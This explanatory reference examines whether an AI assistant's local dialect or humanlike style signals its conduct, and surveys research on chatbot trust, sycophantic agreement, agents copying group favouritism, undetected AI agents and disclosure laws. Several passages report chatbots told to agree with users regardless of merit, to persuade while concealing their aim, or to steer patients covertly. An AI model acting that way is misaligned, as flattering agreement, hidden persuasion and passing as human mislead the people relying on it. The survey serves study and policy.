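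The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in six of the countries. It varied two sets of features independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot.

| Set of features | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, steady and fast replies | Human emoji, a local name, informal tone, varying speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm, asked personal follow-up questions, adapted to the user's style |

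This study tests local markers only indirectly. The chatbot was named "Alex" in English and given a local equivalent in the other languages, but the name changed together with the emoji, tone and timing, so any effect could come from those other features. No participant met a chatbot with a foreign name, and no version used a regional dialect.

The fully humanlike chatbot scored 0.386 points higher than the plain one on a five-point scale of how humanlike it seemed. Each set of features alone added about half that. Perceived intelligence and competence didn't change significantly.

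The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real money at stake. Each participant got 100 points and decided how many to send to the AI. The AI received triple that number and returned some, all or none of them. Someone who sent 50 points and got 75 back would finish with 125, but someone who got nothing back would finish with 50. On average, people sent as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plainest one (d = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. People did send more messages to the humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25).

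The game is strong evidence that a humanlike manner doesn't make people more trusting in general. But the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so people had to decide whether it would be generous against its own interest. A patient who asks about her blood test has to decide whether the assistant is right, which is a different kind of trust. The conversations were also about harmless subjects, and people who are ill or frightened may respond differently to warmth.

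The results varied by country. In Brazil, people who used humanlike versions of the chatbot were keener to use it again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may know humanlike machines well enough to notice when one is inauthentic. A simpler possibility is that emoji and slang from a stranger seemed rude by local standards, in which case the chatbot's human likeness had little to do with the result.

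Neither pattern is well established, because each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if style had no effect anywhere, about five comparisons would look significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and a company shouldn't conclude from them that Brazilians will trust a chatty assistant or that Japanese patients will reject one.

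### Friendly tone and agreement

In the first of these studies, 18% of participants mentioned authenticity when they explained why the chatbot seemed human or didn't. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested how authenticity is affected by two behaviors that often occur together, praising users and agreeing with them. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either complimented users or kept a neutral tone, and either came round to their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how artificial, insincere or eager to please it had seemed, and the researchers reversed these ratings to measure authenticity.

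| Tone | Came round to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. In the group that got both praise and agreement, 26 people expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, agreeable version thought it agreed with him because he was "making good points", but it had been instructed to support whatever opinion he expressed.

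Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with agreement lowers trust, while agreement in a neutral tone raises it. They inferred this from a statistical model of how the ratings were related, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing trust between the four groups. However, compliments also increased social presence, and agreement made people less irritated and resistant. Both effects were associated with more trust.

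The difference in tone was also small, with people rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. The statistical evidence for the authenticity result was only moderate (p = 0.033), so the result needs replicating before anyone builds a product on it.

If this holds up, a neutral tone isn't necessarily the safe choice. A patient might tell the clinic's assistant that a milky tea won't affect her blood test, and the assistant might wrongly agree. She may be more inclined to believe it in a neutral tone than after a compliment, because the compliment would have made her wary. Neutral agreement also seemed to entrench opinions the most. Among people who began with a view for or against self-driving cars, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% for the neutral one that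 presented both sides.

If dialect sounds normal to patients, it may make the assistant's false agreement easier to believe, but if they hear it as flattery, they may become suspicious when the assistant also agrees with everything they say. The clinic has more control over whether the assistant agrees than over how patients hear the dialect, and an assistant that corrects the patient about the tea protects her whether or not it uses dialect.

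## Whether an AI's local style predicts its conduct

People usually learn their dialect and their social norms together, but a developer can give the clinic's assistant a dialect with one line of instructions. If that line changes only the assistant's wording, a patient can't infer from the dialect how the assistant will treat her, and she will be misled if she tries. If the line also changes the assistant's conduct, the dialect is some evidence of how it will treat her, though that may not be the treatment she expects.

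### What one instruction changes

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 language models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured their behaviour. When instructed to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable. In one task, a model judged a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The instruction had no detectable effect on how often models gave in to the user.

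The models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly even without such an instruction. Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The experiment studied personality rather than dialect, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. One of the largest, Qwen3 235B, matched the human pattern 82% of the time, so more capable models may behave more consistently with how they present themselves. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction can change a model's self-presentation without changing its conduct much.

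Training can have wider effects than an instruction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that when researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics, all from a right-wing perspective, its answers on unrelated subjects also shifted ideologically. This suggests that a model trained on a town's speech might also absorb some of the town's attitudes, much as a person gets an accent, manners and opinions from one upbringing.

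In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one version of a Qwen model to support "coastal" sports teams and another to support "southern" ones. Both versions then gave different political answers from the original model, but the researchers found no clear reason for the particular changes. A team is a regional marker, much like a dialect, so a developer who trains a model to sound local can't assume that any change in its conduct will follow local norms. A patient also can't tell from the voice whether the dialect came from training or from one line in a prompt.

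### Learning a hidden norm

An assistant could also learn a community's norms by watching people, as a newcomer to the town would. Hadfield considers this ability essential for AI agents, and Wynn and colleagues tested it in their simulated community. Two established members, both running GPT-5 nano, discussed hard multiple-choice exam questions with a newcomer running Gemma-3 4B, a small open model. The established members helped the newcomer only if it followed a hidden norm. If it broke the norm, it got only the reply "No response."

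The researchers wrote 48 norms that were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Thirty-eight were requirements such as including a check mark, writing fewer than 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten used invented words, such as "velmish" in place of "a". The newcomer began by watching the members and took part more and more over 50 questions.

In the first version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, which included messages that followed the norm. It rarely worked out the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, barely helped.

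This failure may overstate the problem. A person who moves to a new town knows that towns have customs, but the newcomer was not told that the community might have a hidden rule. It was also instructed to find constructive ways to restart a discussion when others avoided it.

Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages before they are sent, and tried four designs for it.

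| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to fit the patterns in members' past conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Writes a description of the norm, then edits the message to fit it |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones and looks for the difference |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, then revises its own guess |

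These modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. The simplest, Direct Edit, followed the norm most often, at 61% on average. Modules running Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while those running the smaller Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano averaged about 35%. Compliance was 61% for norms that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times.

Two of the norms resembled ordinary manners. Across the modules and models, messages opened with a greeting about 30% of the time and ended with a farewell 47% of the time when the community required it. Some differences had little to do with how hard a rule was. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax".

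### Copying habits along with rules

In the next experiment, which is more relevant to local style, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that the community didn't enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member wrote in lower case and another liked exclamation marks. A newcomer that understood the community would copy the smiley face and could ignore the rest.

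The modules also copied the quirks. Those that were better at following the norm copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use the members' refusals, copied less but still copied some. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly inferred that the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish".

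Direct Edit was instructed to make messages match the patterns in past conversations, so it is less surprising that it reproduced a quirk. The other three modules had to identify the rule itself, so their copying is better evidence that they couldn't separate rules from habits.

Suppose the clinic's AI assistant learns from recordings of its receptionists. They all check a caller's date of birth before giving out test results, because they could lose their jobs if they didn't. One of them also calls everybody "love", and another complains about the car park. An assistant that copied all of this would sound local. But it might treat the identity check as just another habit, like these, and drop it when a caller was in a hurry.

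Finally, the researchers gave copying a downside. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. A sonnet takes up more than 100 words, so a newcomer that opened with one had little room left for its answer. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them, but the modules mostly didn't become more selective. Nearly all of them did worse on both the exam questions and the norm, and with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both measures fell by more than half.

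The experiment was limited to one newcomer, a small model, in a community with two members and one kind of task. The norms were deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer couldn't use what it had learned in training about why people care about greetings or privacy. That was the right way to test learning from observation, but a real assistant already knows a lot about human customs. The stronger module models also learned norms better, and today's leading models are far stronger than any open 31-billion-parameter model. The results are a good reason to test an assistant before trusting that it has learned a community's rules, but they don't show that current models can't learn them.

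### Agents that follow their group's example

A second study from October 2026, Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that agents readily follow group norms. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. They played ten rounds in which each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions about who should get points. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group's member minus the points it gave the outsider.

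Agents given only a group name showed strong favouritism, typically about 6 points, when giving points away did not reduce their own. The figure fell to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. The history of play mattered more in that case, adding 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 models. Agents extended this favouritism to strangers with their group's name.

Chen replaced the real games with scripted ones to find out what agents were learning from the history. The table shows average favouritism for five of the models when agents could keep points and saw the candidates' names but not their groups.

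| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the unscripted games, but those splits also created an even norm for it to follow. It showed strong favouritism once the script supplied a different example. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly declined to copy favouritism, so training can limit which norms a model will follow.

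Group labels did predict conduct in one of Chen's tests. After agents moved to another group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. Some agents still said they belonged to their old group while giving their points to the new one. A label can therefore change an agent's conduct if the agent has seen how people with that label behave. Telling an assistant to say "nowt", however, gives it the marker without any record of what local people do.

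The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. A plain-prose version of the prompt removed the effect of history on some smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini. Chen limits the strong claim to nine more capable models, which showed the effect with every wording.

### How both results can hold

The same tendency to imitate could produce both studies' results, though they may look contradictory. In Chen's scripted games, nearly all the point-sharing an agent saw in its group followed the norm, so an agent that copied whatever it saw would follow the norm too. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer that copied everything would pick up both the norm and the quirks, which is roughly what happened.

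The experiments also set different tasks. Chen's agents received a tidy log of who gave what to whom, with the groups marked, and the norm concerned the decision they had to make. The newcomer in the other experiment had to find a rule about symbols or word counts inside long arguments about exam questions. The newcomer's community punished violations, whereas nobody in Chen's main tests punished an agent for dividing points differently. Most of Chen's models were also more capable than the newcomer.

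Adding quirks to Chen's games could test this explanation. For example, one member could always give an odd number of points, while nobody else did so or cared. If agents adopted that habit along with the group's favouritism, indiscriminate copying would explain both studies well. If the stronger models ignored it, the difference would lie mainly in the models.

So an assistant that learns from the clinic's staff may well behave like them. Its dialect would then be some evidence of its conduct, because it learned both from the staff. But it could learn the staff's bad practices as easily as their good ones. If receptionists routinely put callers with foreign names at the back of the queue, an assistant that speaks the local dialect might do so too.

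### When language and conduct change together

A whole language is a stronger cue than a dialect, and models behave differently in different languages. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness. For example, when a taxi driver says "be my guest" at the end of a ride, the passenger should insist on paying. The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios and had another model check each reply against Persian etiquette.

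When a situation called for taarof, no model gave the expected reply more than 42% of the time in English. Native Persian speakers scored 82%, and people with no Iranian background scored 42%. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. This is probably because people who write in Persian usually also practise taarof, so the language and the etiquette appear together in the training data. A model's use of Persian was therefore some evidence that it would follow Persian etiquette.

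General politeness was much weaker evidence. An automatic classifier rated 84% of one model's replies as polite, but only 42% met the Persian standard. A passenger can thank the driver warmly and still break the rule by leaving without paying.

Newer evidence also shows language and conduct changing together, but not always towards local norms. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After controlling for the task, topic and values the user expressed, the company found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most inclined to challenge assumptions and correct details in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good it is.

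Anthropic didn't choose these differences and doesn't yet know whether they reflect local conversational norms or gaps in the training data. As The Decoder notes, a Claude model labelled the values, and the company couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labels. Another evaluation, *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), found that Claude's answers in six languages varied in length and vocabulary but generally lacked local rituals and conventions, reading like translations of English templates.

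*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that agents playing the same game cooperated at different rates depending on the language of the prompt. The wording of the prompts also differed, so the paper doesn't attribute the result to culture.

Even within one language, the kind of text a model is writing can affect its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some choices were trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another. The implied exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between kinds of text, far more than when the researchers only rephrased the question.

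A clinic that tests its assistant only in standard English should repeat its safety tests in dialect, because switching to a chatty local register might change the assistant's conduct as well as its wording, for better or worse. None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps a rule such as confidentiality as well in a regional dialect as in the standard language.

### Which models sound like insiders

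Models sometimes present themselves as members of the community they are discussing without being told to. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) measured this insider positioning in *Not What, But How*. They collected 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums about seven countries: India, China, the Philippines, the United States, South Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three open-weight models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, answered each question. Meta's model, Llama, then judged whether each reply, including its own, took an insider's position.

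Most replies were worded from an outsider's position. The three models received the same questions and the same simple instructions, but Mistral's model, Ministral, used insider wording about 11% more than the other two and ranked first or joint first in all 21 combinations of country and topic. How much a chatbot sounds like a local therefore depends partly on which company trained it, and a reader who takes "we" as a sign of local knowledge may be responding to a quirk of one product.

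Replies with insider wording were also more likely to seem empathetic, validating or emotional, which could make a false claim of membership more persuasive. However, the same Llama model judged both qualities, and a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" could count towards both. Human checkers agreed with most of the judgments about positioning, but one of them rejected a quarter of the judge's insider labels. The audit didn't measure whether insider replies were more accurate or whether the models followed any local norm.

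The task makes a large difference. In *InsideOut* (2025), models wrote interview scripts about various cultures, and GPT-4o took an outsider's position in only 6.5% of its scripts about the United States. That position was far more common in scripts about less well-represented cultures. Writing a script encourages a model to adopt a voice, and answering a question doesn't, so the two studies are compatible. But the insider voice doesn't come from belonging to the community in either case. Models may adopt it most easily for the cultures most common in their training data.

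### Recognising a local without acting on it

An assistant may work out where a user comes from, know the conventions there, and still not follow them. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, because most countries have official units. They wrote nearly 5,000 conversations with users from ten countries. A user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature the thermometer in a picture shows. A helpful answer would be in Celsius.

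After a single clue of this kind, models identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two clues they were almost always right. They were much less reliable at choosing the right units. Llama 3.2 often got the units wrong even when users stated their country. With no clues, models that guessed a country tended to guess the United States, yet they usually answered in metric units.

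Telling the larger models to work out the user's background first and then answer accordingly nearly closed the gap. Smaller models improved but still fell short. The study tested small and mid-sized models, including a fast, inexpensive version of Gemini, so the leading models may need less help.

Han and colleagues found that an instruction about personality barely changed behaviour. The instruction here did change behaviour, because it told the model what to do rather than what personality to have. A clinic that wants its assistant to follow local practice should therefore spell out the steps, such as checking the caller's date of birth and giving results in British units. Telling the assistant to talk like a Yorkshirewoman is unlikely to make it do either.

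### How AI agents change what a marker is worth

AI agents that display a marker affect everyone who relies on it. In the earlier example of two towns whose people mix, a listener who goes by a stranger's marker guesses the stranger's rule correctly 82% of the time. Suppose that a share *a* of those who display the marker are AI agents, and that the agents' behaviour matches it only half the time, as it would if their style had nothing to do with which of the two rules they followed. The marker's accuracy becomes

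0.82(1 − *a*) + 0.5*a*

If half the speakers are AI agents, this comes to 66%. A listener would be right 50% of the time without the marker, so the agents have halved the benefit of listening for it. If the agents keep the norm 98% of the time, the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.98 and the result changes considerably. The formula and table are this reference's own calculations, not findings from a study.

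| Share of speakers who are AI agents | Accuracy if agents match half the time | Accuracy if agents match 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 79% | 84% |
| 25% | 74% | 86% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 90% | 53% | 96% |

AI agents make the marker more accurate if their conduct matches it more often than people's does, which here means more than 82% of the time. The strongest argument for letting agents use local markers is that many dependable assistants could make a town's dialect a better guide to conduct.

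An average of one half can also hide a worse problem in one of the towns. Suppose a company runs the same model in both towns and has it speak the local dialect in each, but the model always takes "seven o'clock" to mean seven. If half the speakers are AI agents, the punctual town's dialect becomes 91% accurate, while the other town's becomes only 41% accurate, which is worse than chance. Engineers at the company might never notice this if they live in the punctual town.

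The favourable column also depends on somebody keeping unreliable agents from using the dialect, which a town can't easily do. If a good assistant follows the norm equally well in standard English, its dialect isn't what makes it reliable. A patient who trusted this assistant because of its dialect could later trust an unreliable one for the same reason.

The formula also assumes that people keep behaving as before. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Participants repeatedly described an abstract shape to random partners, who were sometimes AI agents, and gradually settled on a common description. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the humans, and agreement was 8% stronger than in groups without AI. When they made up a third, neither side fully adapted, and agreement was 23%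 weaker than in groups without AI.

When three-quarters of the group were agents, agreement recovered, but people and agents converged on the agents' way of describing things. These groups used words such as "triangle" and "square", whereas groups led by humans had used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, then increasingly went along with them. If most of the voices on a town's phone lines belonged to AI agents, residents might also pick up the agents' version of the dialect, and children who learned it from a machine would no longer learn the town's rules along with it.

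## Whether disclosure removes the deception

A local voice on a clinic's phone line can lead a patient to believe that she is talking to a person from the town, and that the speaker follows the town's rules and so won't tell her employer about her drinking. If the call opens with "I'm an AI assistant", she learns that the speaker isn't a person, but not whether it keeps confidences.

The notice leaves a patient to work out for herself that a machine didn't grow up anywhere, so its dialect is poor evidence of how it will behave. She could as easily suppose that the assistant learned its manners from the clinic's receptionists. The notice also gives her no reason to think the assistant would break the town's rules, since software might keep a secret better than a receptionist.

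### Whether people can tell without a notice

People often fail to recognise an undisclosed AI agent. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked by text chat in groups of three on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI.

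| Teammate | Judged to be AI | Judged to be human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

Participants suspected the AI agents hardly more often than they suspected one another. Their d′, a measure of how well people tell two categories apart, was 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). A d′ of 0 would mean they suspected humans and AIs equally often. At 0.117, someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 52% of the time, or about 55% of the time at the top of the interval. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

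The conversations did contain enough information to identify the agents. In groups of two humans and one AI, software that analysed the same messages picked out the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The agents used fewer grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and their vocabulary was more varied. They were also more conversational, which participants tended to take as a sign of a human. A chatty local style could therefore make patients less likely to suspect an AI, even though chattiness was more typical of the AI in these conversations.

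Participants' trust depended on how an agent treated them. Agents instructed to be supportive scored 5.57 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.87 for those instructed to be contrarian and 5.47 for human teammates. Being supportive is different from adopting local conventions, but an agent can still do either after people are told it is an AI.

The experiment covered short text conversations in which nobody had warned participants about AI. A voice might make an agent easier or harder to recognize. Still, the result is a good reason to require a notice wherever people expect to meet other people, because they can't be relied on to recognize an agent without one.

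### What an AI label changes

Most people who use a chatbot already know it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a label still makes a difference to them. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to win their support for it using facts and evidence, and to keep this aim secret. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both saying that the content was AI-generated.

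Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 when the chatbot was labeled as an AI and by 12.6 points when it wasn't. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't meaningfully change how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

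An earlier experiment with written messages had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some readers learned that an AI had written the text, some believed that a human expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. These readers presumably had less idea who the author was, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The label may also have mattered little because the quality of an argument, such as one about college athletes' pay, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

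In sales, disclosure has had a far larger effect. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which revealing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by over 79%. The 2019 experiment used phone calls, so many customers probably assumed that a person was calling until told otherwise. Customers also had less experience with capable AI then, and might react less strongly today.

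A notice should therefore matter more on the clinic's phone line than in its text messages, because a caller who hears a fluent Yorkshire voice may believe she has reached the front desk. If she would rather talk to a person about her drinking, the notice lets her ask for one. That is a substantial benefit even if the notice doesn't change how she judges the assistant's advice.

None of these experiments asked people whether they expected the AI to follow their community's rules. Persuasion is an imperfect substitute, because a reader can check an argument by thinking about it, but a patient who is promised confidentiality has to judge whoever makes the promise. A label might affect her trust in the promise more than it affected opinions about policy. But it would do so by making her warier of AI in general, so the effect would be the same whether or not the assistant keeps secrets.

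Knowing that a system is an AI does not stop people from responding to it socially. In the ten-country study, participants who knew their chatbot was an AI still rated it humanlike.

### Revealing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions. These participants knew which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to conceal its aim. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also argued back more in their own minds, found the conversation more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

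Participants saw all this information at once, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. An order to hide one's aims looks bad in itself, so a clinic with nothing to hide might get a milder reaction. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, while a real voter could close the window as soon as the notice appeared.

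Pointing out a system's tactics can also affect trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a conversation with an AI agent. The interface reduced how far the agent shifted people's beliefs. Average trust in the agent's good intentions was 3.51 among people who saw the disclosures and 5.02 among those who didn't, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Ratings of the agent's ethics fell the most, and ratings of its capability fell less. This comes closer than the other experiments to correcting a belief about conduct, because people became more doubtful about the agent's intentions towards them.

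Timing also seemed to matter. After the researchers told everyone about the agent's real incentive at the end, people who had seen the disclosures during the conversation still rated its advice lower than people who had only just learned the truth. An explanation in the clinic's privacy policy, or at the end of a call, may therefore come too late to undo the impression the voice has made.

But lower trust is an improvement only if people were trusting too much. The political chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and nobody measured whether the disclosure helped people tell its good arguments from its bad ones. Suppose the clinic's full explanation halved the invented gain from dialect, so that patients accepted 75% of the assistant's answers instead of 90%. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and patients can't tell which answers are wrong, the clinic's greater honesty would lead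 them to accept 1.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 13.5 fewer right ones.

This is a reason to also tell patients something that helps them judge individual answers, such as which guideline an answer comes from or when to check with a nurse. They should still be told the purpose, because they are entitled to know it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also found that trust in AI in general mostly fell after the experiment, whether or not people had seen the disclosures. If that happens outside the laboratory, one company's manipulative assistant could make patients suspicious of a clinic's honest one.

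### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied to companies and public bodies that supply AI systems intended to interact directly with people, such as chatbots. They must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 50(1) unchanged. A grace period until 2 December covered only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by older systems.

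A Yorkshire clinic is outside the EU, but the same assistant in Cork would need a notice. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice has to make explicit that the speaker is artificial, not human. On the phone, that means a spoken statement at the start, since a distinctive tone isn't enough. The Commission expects reminders to be necessary in some contexts, including health advice, and the system should also disclose that it is artificial whenever somebody asks what it is.

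Under these guidelines, how an assistant speaks matters mainly because it affects whether the notice can be left out. A realistic human voice or natural speech patterns make it less obvious that the speaker is an AI, so an assistant with a convincing Cork accent is more likely to need the notice than one that sounds robotic. Once the assistant has given the notice, Article 50(1) doesn't restrict its accent or require the company to explain it.

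Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking appointments or negotiating contracts should also disclose on whose behalf they act. A patient would then know that the assistant works for the clinic and whom to hold responsible, but she still wouldn't know what it does with her information.

Other EU rules may cover local style that misleads people. The Commission points out that a system can comply with Article 50 and still break the Act's prohibitions, which include certain harmful manipulative techniques. Consumer law also forbids companies from misleading people about the main characteristics of a service. A supplier that falsely advertised an assistant as the work of people in Cork might break that rule, but a breach would be much harder to show if the assistant used a dialect without any such claim.

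China regulates humanlike design more directly. Its interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2 covers public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. So the measures regulate how companies build and run these services, as well as what they tell users.

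An AI companion that spoke Sichuanese and acted like an old friend from Chengdu would fall within that definition because of the continuing emotional relationship. The definition doesn't single out dialect or claims to belong to a community. Latham & Watkins contrast the services it covers with others such as automated customer service, so an assistant that only answers questions about blood tests would probably fall outside it. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main target as the risk that humanlike behaviour will be used to influence people. It also describes separate draft rules on virtual human characters.

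American states have passed narrower laws. California's 2018 law on bots forbids using one online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable, so the law deals only with the false belief that a person is speaking. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to customers who clearly ask, and requires people in licensed professions to disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk conversations.

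Laws on companion chatbots also impose some duties about conduct. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders for users known to be minors. New York's law on AI companions also requires recurring notices and a procedure for suicidal users. Neither law prohibits chatbots from using a local style, and California's excludes bots used only for customer service.

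A second California law from 2025, AB 489, comes closest to a rule about false membership. It forbids AI systems to use wording that implies a licensed health professional is providing the advice. An AI system that says "We doctors recommend" could therefore break the law, but one that says "we here look after our own" would not. Legislators evidently can write a rule against claiming to belong to a group, though this is easier for a profession, which has a register of members, than for a town.

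### Explaining the dialect

A clinic could use a fuller notice to explain to patients why the assistant sounds local. The EU's rules on political advertising offer a model, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a better template for persuasive chatbots. Political advertisers must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria. The rules don't govern chatbots, but the clinic could follow the same principle.

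| What the clinic could tell a patient | What she would learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI." | Nobody from the town is speaking | Why it sounds local |
| "I'm using this dialect because of your postcode." | The software chose the style for her | What the clinic hopes to gain |
| "Our supplier chose it because patients accept more advice in dialect." | Who chose the style, and why | Whether the advice is right |
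| "The clinic is responsible for what I do. We don't share calls with employers." | A rule about conduct, and who answers for it | Whether the clinic keeps the rule |

Only the last of these directly addresses whether the assistant follows the town's rule about confidences. Explaining the dialect can stop her from treating it as evidence of good conduct, but the clinic has to tell her separately how the assistant behaves.

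A disclosure can also leave out the most important fact. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers told some participants that an assistant would tailor its answers to their field of study, occupation and hobbies, but not that it had been instructed to argue that experts were exaggerating a risk involving a city's flood barriers. The city was fictional, so nobody was harmed. But a real company could tell a patient that its assistant uses her dialect "to serve you better" without telling her that the assistant is also steering her towards a private scan.

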